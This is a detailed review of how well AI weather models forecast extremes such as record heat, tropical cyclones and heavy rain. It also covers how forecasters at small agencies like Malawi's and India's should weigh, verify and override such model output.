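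Wessel and colleagues argue that much of what Zhang and colleagues found comes from comparing different kinds of forecast. GraphCast estimates the average of the possible outcomes, while the single IFS forecast is one possible outcome and can reach extreme values. This difference explains why GraphCast forecasts too few records, but not why its errors on record days were larger. In the coastal town, the average forecast is 4.2°C too low on days that reach 44°C. A single run drawn at random from the two outcomes is exactly right on 30% of those days and 6°C too low on the rest, so its typical error is larger, at √(0.7 × 6²) = 5.0°C. The single IFS forecast must therefore have had some other advantage, such as its finer grid, being scored against a reference from its own system, or a real ability, which the AI models lacked, to predict records.

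The two studies are compatible, because one tested single forecasts and the other tested ensembles. An agency that can get a good AI ensemble has reason to use it for record heat, but should be wary of single AI forecasts. Neither study shows whether AI models can extrapolate beyond their training data. A record temperature for London is ordinary in much of the world, so a global model's training data includes many hotter days from elsewhere.

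### Removing the strongest storms from training

Testing extrapolation properly requires control over a model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this by retraining the AI model FourCastNet on edited versions of ERA5. One version left out every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three classes on the hurricane scale. Another left out the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained the model five times on each version and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

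In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The models trained on strong cyclones forecast this fairly well, though about a day late. The models trained without them forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its central pressure staying above 980 hPa. Category 5 storms in ERA5 have a central pressure below 970 hPa. A forecaster using these models would have seen a moderate Category 3 hurricane and no sign that the forecast was wrong. The same pattern held across the 20 storms.

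Muting can't explain the difference, because Sun and colleagues trained all the versions in the same way. The smaller training set can't explain it either, because removing samples at random did little harm. The models trained without strong cyclones did just as well on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms, so an agency that checked only these would have found nothing wrong.

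When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data, the model could still forecast some Category 5 storms there. In the western Pacific, it did about as well as the fully trained model on 3 of 13 such storms. Deep storms outside the tropics, which remained in all the training sets, did not help in the same way, probably because different processes drive them. The model seems to need examples of the same kind of storm, but they can come from another ocean. The experiment covered one model and one hazard, and repeating it with newer models would be expensive.

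### The 2024 rain in Dubai

Learning from other regions may also explain GraphCast's well-known success in forecasting the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the time and place right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

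The storm was of a common type, and the training data contained many like it elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues also found that regions as far away as the Atlantic and the Pacific have some influence on GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai. It is therefore plausible that GraphCast learned from those other storms. Proving this would require removing them from the training data and retraining the model, which the team considered too expensive.

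ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the rain fairly well, so the case doesn't show that AI did better. A forecast that matches ERA5 also does not necessarily match the rain that fell. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report 144 mm in 24 hours at Dubai Airport and 259.5 mm at the wettest station in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. A perfect forecast of the average over a 100 km square would still have understated the danger in the worst-hit places.

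GraphCast did poorly on rain that was extreme for the whole hemisphere. In each of the five strongest storms of the same type between 2020 and 2023, more than 90 mm fell in 12 hours, and GraphCast's five-day forecasts predicted far less. An island agency that fears a cyclone stronger than any in its own history therefore has some reason to trust an AI forecast if other islands have had worse, but less reason if the storm would be exceptional anywhere.

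### Rain, wind and humid heat

The review by Messori and colleagues covers more kinds of weather, but mostly older models. It includes only peer-reviewed work, so it omits Wessel and colleagues' preprint. Only a few of its 73 papers deal with records, and nearly all of those test single forecasts. Its conclusion that physics-based models are better at forecasting records therefore depends heavily on Zhang and colleagues and on studies of individual events.

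For heavy rain, the review found mixed evidence. In Bangladesh, GraphCast had the smallest typical error for rainfall one to three days ahead. For extreme rain, it had more false alarms than ECMWF's and the American weather service's models and a lower *critical success index*, which is

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

An agency that chose its model by typical error would have picked the worst of the three for flood warnings.

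In July 2021, rain in Henan province broke China's hourly record. GraphCast predicted the location better than the high-resolution IFS, and its forecasts from a few days before also had better timing. But it underestimated the total, even in forecasts started as the rain began. A forecaster could have used GraphCast to decide where to warn people and the IFS to judge how much rain to expect.

AI wind forecasts are also less reliable for the very strongest winds than for ordinary strong winds. Bris, the model that MET Norway adapted for Malawi, forecast strong winds over Norway better than the IFS did. But it did worse than the Nordic physics-based model on the strongest winds, and it missed the peak winds near the centre of Storm Poly. Malawi's team suspected that the model had a similar weakness during the storm of December 2025, so the problem may have existed before the model was adapted.

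Humid heat is harder to assess because AI models may not forecast the humidity data needed. In April 2023, heat and humidity together reached dangerous levels in Bangladesh and eastern India. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compares forecasts of this event using the *heat index*, which combines temperature and humidity to estimate how hot it feels. None of the AI models tested forecast humidity at ground level, so the paper uses humidity at a pressure of 1,000 hPa, usually a little above the ground. With this substitute, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh by more than the high-resolution IFS did.

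A health ministry that relied on these forecasts would have received too mild a warning. But ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis also differed considerably on ground-level humidity, so the size of the errors is uncertain. Humidity measurements from stations could settle this. Agencies should also ask whether a model forecasts ground-level humidity, because a model can score well on temperature without doing so.

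Agencies that already run a regional physics-based model, like those of Malawi, Kenya and Ethiopia, may be able to combine its strengths with those of an AI model. The AI model supplies the large-scale weather around the region, and the regional model calculates the local detail. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional model combined with Pangu-Weather gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when it was combined with the American global model. This was a single event, and the usual gain is probably smaller.

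### Cyclones in 2025 and 2026

Messori and colleagues found that AI models predict the paths of tropical cyclones well but underestimate their strength. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, first used AI models in real time in 2025. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble predicted Atlantic storm positions slightly better than NHC's own forecasters up to three days ahead. It also did very well in the eastern Pacific two to five days ahead. In preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms, reported by TechSpot, its average error five days ahead was 165 nautical miles (about 305 km), compared with 360 nautical miles (about 667 km) for the American weather service's global model.

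Results for storm strength varied widely between AI models. In preliminary figures from Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), Google's model ranked first for position and strength in both oceans. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model beat its physics-based one on position but had basically no skill at predicting strength. An agency therefore can't assume that an AI model that predicts cyclone tracks well is also a good guide to wind damage.

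Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied cyclones in all oceans. For 41 storms in 2025, they measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual path. FGN did better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the storms. But FGN and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium range, while the IFS stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analysis on average. The AI ensembles also had calibration errors.

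Google's model at NHC, which is based on FGN according to CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, has nevertheless had good preliminary results. The difference may partly come from how NHC prepares the forecasts. NHC shifts each model's latest available run to match the storm's current observed position and strength, which removes part of any constant error, whereas Chalumeau and colleagues took the peak winds straight from maps with a grid of about 28 km. They also found that wind and pressure in FGN's storms were related in nearly the same way as in the analysis, so a correction for strength might work without making the rest of the forecast worse. A small agency could try an adjustment like NHC's, using a satellite estimate of the storm's current strength.

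NHC's results come from only two ocean regions. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues cited research showing that AI models' errors in cyclone strength are particularly large in the eastern hemisphere. Mozambique, Madagascar and Bangladesh are all in that hemisphere, so their agencies shouldn't assume that Atlantic results apply.

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, almost 300 km/h. It killed 45 people there and caused $8.8 billion in damage, according to preliminary figures in Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Jamaica has a small weather service and receives its cyclone guidance from the US National Hurricane Center (NHC). Weak steering winds made the path hard to predict, and Google's model predicted it considerably better than any other individual model. NHC's forecasters did about as well. The position they predicted four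 days before landfall was only 11 nautical miles off.

The forecasters predicted Melissa's strength more accurately than every model at lead times of up to four days. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a 40-knot tropical storm, they predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. They gave nearly three days' notice of Category 5. Local 10 reported that Google's model had given them extra confidence to forecast such rapid strengthening. Jamaica therefore benefited from an AI model through specialists who could compare it with many other models and with measurements from aircraft. Most cyclone regions have no routine flights into storms, and an agency there that used the model alone might not get as good a wind forecast.

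In 2026 NHC added Google's model to some of the blends its forecasters use. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts showed the potential for Hurricane Isaias a week before the storm formed. Isaias hit the south-eastern United States in October. Dan Brown, NHC's operations chief, said AI models had done "quite well" on its path, but warned that forecasts of path or strength from individual models can change wildly from one run to the next. These are officials' impressions, and the full error statistics for 2026 will come after the season.

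### Judging a model by past disasters

The forecaster's dilemma described earlier also arises when a provider shows how well its model would have forecast a famous disaster. In the coastal town, a provider could add 3°C to every forecast, and anyone who looked only at the record days would prefer the altered model. Its error would fall from 4.2°C to 1.2°C on the days that reached 44°C, but rise from 1.8°C to 4.8°C on the days that peaked at 38°C, and the town would get a false alarm on each of those cooler days.

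Choosing events by the damage they caused can bias a comparison in another way. Pasche and colleagues point out that some disasters may have been so harmful because the forecasts in use at the time were poor. A list of damaging events would make the older model look worse than it usually is, because the list is less likely to include occasions when that model gave a good warning and people got out in time.

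The cyclone results also cover only real storms. Chalumeau and colleagues chose cyclones already known to have reached hurricane strength, and NHC's track and intensity scores leave out systems that never became cyclones. Neither set of scores measures how often a model forecasts a storm that never forms. Repeated evacuations for such storms could cost a small island a lot of money and make people less willing to leave the next time.

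One remedy is to choose the cases by what the model forecast. Zhang and colleagues did this for occasions when both the IFS and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record. The IFS still had smaller errors, though there were far fewer events to compare. An agency could list every day in a rainy season when the model forecast more than 50 mm, then look up how much fell. It would also need a list of the days when more than 50 mm fell, to find the ones the model missed. One season will rarely include a record, but the lists can show whether a model that did well on a past disaster also gives false alarms.

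## How forecasters use output they cannot check

A forecaster on duty may have only an hour to decide whether to trust a model's forecast. The model might predict 20 mm of rain for a valley where the forecaster expects 80 mm. A record of the model's past hits and misses would help, but few agencies that receive its forecasts have one. The forecaster can go wrong by trusting the model too much or too little.

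*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. A forecaster makes an error of *commission* by acting on a wrong signal, such as warning of a storm that appears in the model's output when satellite images show clear sky. An error of *omission* is missing something because the aid did not flag it, such as a storm on satellite images that nobody opened because the model's map showed no rain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) contrasts automation bias with *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the advice is more reliable. Its example is the American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

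A forecaster can reasonably rely on a model that is right more often than they would be, even though some of its forecasts will be wrong. An agency that has never verified its model does not know how much to rely on it, so the agency cannot tell whether a forecaster who follows the model is biased or sensible.

### When to override a model

Suppose a forecaster and a model disagree 100 times about whether heavy rain is coming, and the model is right 70 times. The forecaster would make 30 errors by always following the model and 70 by always overriding it. But anyone who reviewed only the 30 errors would see a forecaster who kept giving in to a machine against better judgement.

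Now suppose that ten of the disagreements came when a cyclone was near, and the forecaster was right in eight of them.

| Rule | Errors in 10 cyclone cases | Errors in 90 other cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Always override it | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Override it only for cyclones | 2 | 22 | 24 |

Overriding the model only for cyclones cuts the errors from 30 to 24. The benefit is probably larger than that, because a wrong cyclone forecast usually does more harm than a wrong forecast on an ordinary wet day.

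The agency can only find this rule if it has recorded, for each case, the model's forecast, the forecaster's own forecast before seeing the model's, and the outcome. Issued warnings don't show the forecaster's original forecast, and memory is a poor substitute for records because people tend to remember the cyclones they got right.

Even with an archive, ten cases are few. If the forecaster and the model were equally good at predicting cyclones, the forecaster would be right in at least eight of ten disagreements about one time in 18. An agency that searched its archive for any type of weather in which its forecasters did well would probably find one by luck. It should treat a rule based on such a result as provisional and keep counting cases.

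### Experiments with automated aids

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch a map, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computer that prompted them to respond. Across 100 events, the computer failed to prompt them six times when a response was needed and gave a wrong instruction another six times. The researchers told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

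When the computer gave no prompt, students using it missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students without it. The students using the computer also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although their gauges or map showed that the instructions were wrong.

The students with the computer still did better, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right when the computer was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. Taking the computer away would have prevented automation bias but made the results worse. A warning service could be worse off with the computer if the extra errors were on cyclones and the extra correct responses were on ordinary showers.

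On average, the students guessed that the computer was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so their errors did not come from overestimating it. Errors were more common among students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. Telling forecasters that a model can be wrong may therefore prevent fewer errors than making clear who has to look at the satellite images.

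The experiment also differs from forecasting at small agencies because the students had perfect gauges, which they neglected. A forecaster responsible for a valley without a rain gauge may have nothing to check the model against, so following its mistake may be the best available choice. Automation bias is a problem only when the forecaster has some way to check the model, such as a satellite image, a call to a local observer or a second model.

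Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Five other indicators of fire were available, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to act on. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

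Newer experiments, mostly in medicine, have tested AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

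The same sequence could happen unplanned if an AI weather model forecast ordinary days well for months and then badly underestimated a cyclone. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement. This figure is not directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because it depends partly on how often the AI was wrong, while they cover only wrong suggestions. Time pressure did not make overturned judgements more frequent, but it made the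 resulting errors larger, which is a concern for forecasters working as a storm approaches.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, found a similar result. In the trial, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice but had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

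Automation bias may be weaker among working forecasters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting the bias had used paid online participants, who had no stake in the task and knew little about it. Experts doing something close to their own job showed much weaker bias or none. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so professional experience does not reliably protect against the bias.

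### What happens in weather offices

American forecasters were arguing about how much to rely on computer guidance decades before AI weather models. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman, who led scientific services for the US National Weather Service's Western Region, warned of "meteorological cancer" in the service. He observed that forecasters could come to work, accept the computer's forecast, put it into words and go home without using their own knowledge. They had good reason to do so, because forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticized if they were wrong and seldom got credit otherwise.

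Snellman's evidence from Chicago was weak. Forecast scores there had declined slightly over six years and then risen, which could have had many causes, as Snellman acknowledged. The results for low cloud at 16 airports in 1976 were more convincing. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, and the automated guidance only 11%, yet the official scoring method rated the two about equal. Hit rates leave out false alarms, but the case shows how a general score can fail to show what forecasters contribute in conditions dangerous for aircraft.

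Forecasters also add less when the model is better. For days with at least an inch of rain, forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center improved on two American models by 20–40% over two decades, but on ECMWF's single forecast by only 5–15%. A statistically corrected average of several models is even harder to beat. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts versus Model Output Statistics* that such averages had done particularly well against humans in forecasting contests. An agency with three forecasters would probably gain little from having them adjust temperatures every day, and more from having them spend that time on storms.

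Cyclone forecasting is one area where specialists still seem to add something, as American forecasters did during Hurricane Melissa. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) tested this on 1,150 cases. The researchers trained a neural network to predict changes in wind speed over 24 hours, with and without the discussions that forecasters write about each storm. Adding the discussions reduced the average error by 6.6%, from 10.13 to 9.46 knots, so the text contained useful information that was missing from the network's other data. That information may have come from the forecasters' judgement or from measurements and model results they mentioned, so the study does not show how well they would do without those sources.

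Large weather services have given their forecasters time to get to know AI models before relying on them. At the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), staff and partners verified AI tools before using them for any decisions in 2025, according to WUWF's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). NHC's specialists now choose the models that suit a particular storm and blend them. They also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, according to NHC's operations chief in an AFP report published by eNCA.

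Before Germany's weather service put its new AI model into operation, forecasters compared it with other models almost daily, looking mainly at rain, temperature, wind and pressure up to three days ahead. *AICON* (2026), the paper on the model, reports that they judged its rain forecasts to be as good as those of the service's physics-based model. In a few extreme cases the AI model underestimated the heaviest rain, but so did other models. The forecasters' judgements were impressions without scores, but they gave the forecasters a sense of when to doubt the model, and the forecasters could check them against some of the best observations in the world.

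Interviews suggest that American forecasters are neither strongly for nor strongly against AI. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, interviewed 29 of them between 2021 and 2023 and found them tentatively open to using it. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, which surveyed participants in a 2021 severe-weather exercise, found few differences between how they judged machine-learning products and other guidance. Both studies began before AI models could compete with the best physics-based ones. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) is more recent, but its 18 interviewees were also meteorologists in the United States.

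No published study seems to have measured how often forecasters at a small agency follow or override an AI model, or how often they are right to do so. The American and German results may not apply there. A forecaster with few observations and no colleague on shift may rely on the model more. But someone who has watched storms form over the same lake for 20 years may know things that a model with a 28 km grid cannot represent, and would then be right to override it more often.

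### What Malawi's forecasters have said

The closest thing to such a study comes from Malawi, where researchers held interviews and focus groups with forecasters at the weather service, DCCMS, during the pilot, from April to October 2025. MET Norway says the aim was to learn what forecasters expected from AI, let them voice concerns and give them a stake in the system.

*Democratizing Weather Forecasting in Least Developed Countries through AI-Based Weather Prediction* (Abdel-Fattah, Østvand and colleagues) sums up the result as "a double-edged sword: many perceived benefits, but also challenges", and adds that the forecasters raised needs beyond the technology. The published summaries don't list the concerns or how many forecasters held them. Most of the named comments come from managers, such as DCCMS's deputy director, Amos Mtonya, who called the pilot a "huge opportunity".

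Project slides give some idea of what the agency wants. Mtilatila and Skålin list stronger early warnings, specialised forecasts and an AI assistant for daily tasks among the possible benefits. Østvand and colleagues report priorities for DCCMS that mostly concern work outside the model: maintaining instruments, managing data, linking forecasts to their likely impacts, and making sure that people receive and understand them.

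In these discussions, forecasters mostly described their expectations, because the system only began running at DCCMS in February 2026. The interviewers also worked for the provider, and forecasters may soften their criticism of a long-standing partner. DCCMS's forecasters have since begun to give feedback on the system itself. Their reasons for rejecting particular forecasts would be more useful to other agencies than their general opinion of AI, especially if someone recorded each reason with the weather that followed.

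### Forecasting first without the aid

Agencies can reduce automation bias by having forecasters write down their own forecast before they open the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software, cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. That evidence comes from outside weather forecasting.

The method also provides the missing part of the archive in the override example. With it, an agency can measure how far its forecasters move towards the model, using a formula that Rosbach and colleagues describe:

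weight of advice = (final forecast − own first forecast) / (model's forecast − own first forecast)

If a forecaster first expects 40 mm of rain, the model predicts 80 mm and the final forecast is 60 mm, the forecaster has given the model a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the forecaster ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the forecaster adopted its figure. On average, people move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although in one study family doctors moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Moving about halfway is reasonable if the two estimates are independent and similarly accurate. If the archive shows that the model is much more accurate than the forecaster for ordinary rain, a weight of 0.5 on ordinary days is too low.

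Making a forecast before seeing the model's takes time, and forecasters have the least time when a storm is near. It also requires information that does not come from the model. Satellite images, station readings and reports from neighbouring countries may be enough for the next few hours, but a five-day forecast made from them would be little better than climatology. An agency could limit the exercise to one figure for tomorrow's rain at each of two places with working gauges.

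### Scoring forecasters against the model

Snellman's region tried to change forecasters' incentives. From December 1975, it compared each office's rain probabilities with the automated guidance and sent out a weekly ranking of offices by their percentage improvement over the guidance in Brier score. It used only two stations in each forecast area to keep the work manageable. The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe, so they gained nothing by departing from the guidance just to look independent.

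In the first winter, the region issued its best rain forecasts yet, and its forecasters beat the guidance by more than ever before for the later parts of the forecast period. Snellman credited the programme. One winter without a comparison group is weak evidence, and the guidance had also been improving. But the scheme is cheap, and it rewards forecasters both for finding the model's weaknesses and for leaving its output unchanged when it is right. A very small agency should probably score the office as a whole, because a ranking of three forecasters would mostly reflect who was on duty in easy weather.

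### Showing disagreement and keeping a second source

If two models give very different forecasts for tomorrow, the forecaster can see which part of the forecast needs a closer look. The evidence that comparing models helps is indirect and comes mostly from blending them. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) found that combining ECMWF's AI model with physics-based ones improved forecasts even when the AI model was less accurate. This shows that the models make partly different errors, but not that a forecaster who sees them disagree will pick the right one.

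AI models tend to miss the same record-breaking events, so a physics-based model is a better check on an AI model than a second AI model would be. However, the physics-based and AI models may both start from the same faulty analysis of current conditions. Running them side by side, as Malawi does, lets forecasters compare them every day.

The second source also has to work during a disaster. Malawi lost its own physics-based model to a power shortage just as Cyclone Jude arrived. During a power shortage, a regional centre's maps, which a forecaster can open on a phone, may be more useful than another model on the same power supply.

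People who have a second source may still not look at it, as Skitka's students showed with their gauges. In a later experiment with 144 students, Skitka added a second crew member to some of the flights and the word "Verify" to some of the computer's instructions. Neither change reduced errors. A rule that a second person must approve each warning, or a legal duty of human oversight, could fail in the same way if that person sees only the same model output. Having the second person start from the satellite images and station reports would probably help more.

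### Training and explanations

In the same experiment, students who learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students they must verify every instruction, without explaining these errors, did not significantly help. No form of training reduced omission errors, which may be more dangerous for a warning service because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

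Evidence from AI studies is no clearer. All the doctors in the Pakistan study had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still misled many of them. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped somewhat. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 American military cadets and 702 members of the public a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which may reflect their training or the kind of people who become cadets.

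Training forecasters on a particular model's faults seems more promising than giving them general warnings, though no one has tested it in a small weather agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later, and suggests helping users form accurate expectations of its performance. Malawi could show new forecasters the December 2025 case, in which the AI spread heavy rain over too wide an area, before they see a month of good forecasts. In July 2025 DCCMS held a five-day course on interpreting model output and using forecasting tools (DCCMS, *Numerical Weather Prediction and Forecasting Tools Training for Meteorologists*, 2025). The next course could easily include cases like the December one.

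Developers often try to earn forecasters' trust in other ways. Moldovan and colleagues write that forecasters value physically plausible output and recognisable weather patterns, and present selected case studies to show that the AIFS produces both. But plausible output can be badly wrong. For example, the models trained without strong cyclones produced believable hurricanes that were far too weak.

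According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of how a model reached its output reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it in other cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations are therefore least likely to prevent over-reliance at the agencies with the fewest means of checking a forecast.

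In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025), Kim, Choi and colleagues asked users in South Korea what they needed from a rainfall model. The users wanted to see its reasoning, its confidence, and its past performance in different kinds of rain. An interface with this information increased their trust and helped them make decisions. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and ideally users would trust it less for the kinds of rain it forecasts badly. Performance by type of rain is the most useful of the three here, because forecasters can use it to decide when to override the model. An agency without an archive can't produce these figures itself, but a provider with hindcasts and some local observations can.

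## Testing a forecast for an agency that cannot test it

A provider, a university or a regional centre can run many of the tests that a small agency cannot. The most thorough public example comes from India, where outside researchers tested AI models before a government ministry sent forecasts based on them to farmers.

### Hindcasts scored on a farmer's decision

A farmer who plants after the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, by Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, therefore tests how well models predict the date the monsoon arrives locally. In this test, the monsoon arrives with the first five-day wet spell after 2 June that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell there.

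Masiwal and colleagues compared the IFS and six AI models with records from India's rain gauges. The AI models were the AIFS, GraphCast, GenCast, FuXi, FuXi-S2S, which forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and Google's NeuralGCM, which computes large-scale air movements from equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma described earlier, they started hindcasts twice a week from early May until the monsoon arrived, instead of only shortly before a known onset. They counted a predicted onset date as a false alarm if it was off by more than three days, or more than five days for forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

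AI models run so quickly that the team could produce hindcasts for up to 60 years with the same versions that would later run live. But most of the models had been trained on data from 1979 onwards, which left about six recent years for a fair test, with one monsoon onset in each. The team therefore added 1965–1978. An agency with paper rainfall records from the 1960s and 1970s has test data that most AI models were not trained on, and it may be worth paying someone to type them up. ERA5 can supply the starting conditions for those years, but they are less accurate than today's because there was little satellite data, so the hindcasts may understate how well a model performs now.

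In India's main monsoon region, most models forecasting the 2019–2024 monsoon onsets up to 15 days ahead had errors about two days smaller than climatology's, with a similar rate of false alarms. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than climatology. The ensembles were generally overconfident, and no model was best in every region and on every measure.

Practical limits also affected the choice of models for the farmers' forecasts. The team ruled out FuXi-S2S because its code was not public, GraphCast because it did poorly more than two weeks ahead, and FuXi because in some years it never predicted an onset. GenCast did well but needed about 100 times as much computing as the others, which made it hard to test over many years. That left the AIFS and NeuralGCM. In 2025 the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for more than two weeks, and the two models scored as follows in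 the main monsoon region.

| Forecast | Average error (days) | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology, 1–15 days ahead | 6.0 | 17.5% | 39% |
| AIFS, 1–15 days ahead | 2.3 | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| NeuralGCM, 1–15 days ahead | 2.5 | 8.2% | 17% |
| Climatology, 16–30 days ahead | 6.0 | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| AIFS, 16–30 days ahead | 6.8 | 34% | 23.9% |
| NeuralGCM, 16–30 days ahead | 4.9 | 29.9% | 11.8% |

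Over the whole season, the AIFS did worse than climatology on all three measures at 16 to 30 days. An agency that saw only the maps of both models' forecasts from 20 May would have expected too much of the AIFS, because those maps show the coming dry spell over central India.

Hindcasts also differ from live forecasts in their starting data. ERA5 arrives a few days late, so a live forecast has to start from an operational analysis. For NeuralGCM, the American analysis lacked two cloud variables and some of the height levels that the model needs, so the team had to estimate them. The forecasts from 20 May were much the same with either set of starting data, though the detailed scores differed somewhat. A provider that offers hindcasts should run at least a few of them from the data it will use live.

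### How the forecasts reached farmers

In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare texted weekly forecasts of monsoon onset to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe how they turned the AI models' output into probabilities worth sending.

They began by making climatology harder to beat. In one area of central India, the monsoon arrives in the week after 26 June in about 9% of years. But a farmer who has seen no monsoon rain by 26 June can rule out every year with an earlier onset, which leaves only about one year in five. The chance for the coming week is then

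P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset so far)

or about 42%. A forecast of 30% would seem informative next to 9%, but it would mislead a farmer who already had good reason to expect 42%.

More than a week ahead, the AI models did not reliably beat this updated climatology, so the team combined the two in a regression instead of sending out the AI forecasts alone. The regression gives the probability of onset in each of the next four weeks, and it can give the rainfall forecasts more weight for next week than for the fourth. In tests on 2000–2024, the combined forecast's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than the updated climatology's, and it kept some advantage for all four weeks. For 1965–1978, the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks.

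India has 124 years of gauge records, which few countries can match. When the team calculated the climatology from fewer years, the combined forecast lost little accuracy, which is encouraging for agencies with short records. But the team still fitted the regression to 25 years of gauge data in 32 areas, so a country with five years of readings could not copy the method without changing it.

The live season exposed a timing problem that no hindcast would have revealed. In seven areas, the local onset came before any forecast went out. In five more, a forecast went out one to three days after the onset, because messages continued until India's weather service had declared the monsoon's arrival. Aitken and colleagues left these cases out of their 2025 scores because the cases don't reflect the model's accuracy. Someone judging the whole service should count them, since a farmer can't use a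 planting forecast that arrives after the rain.

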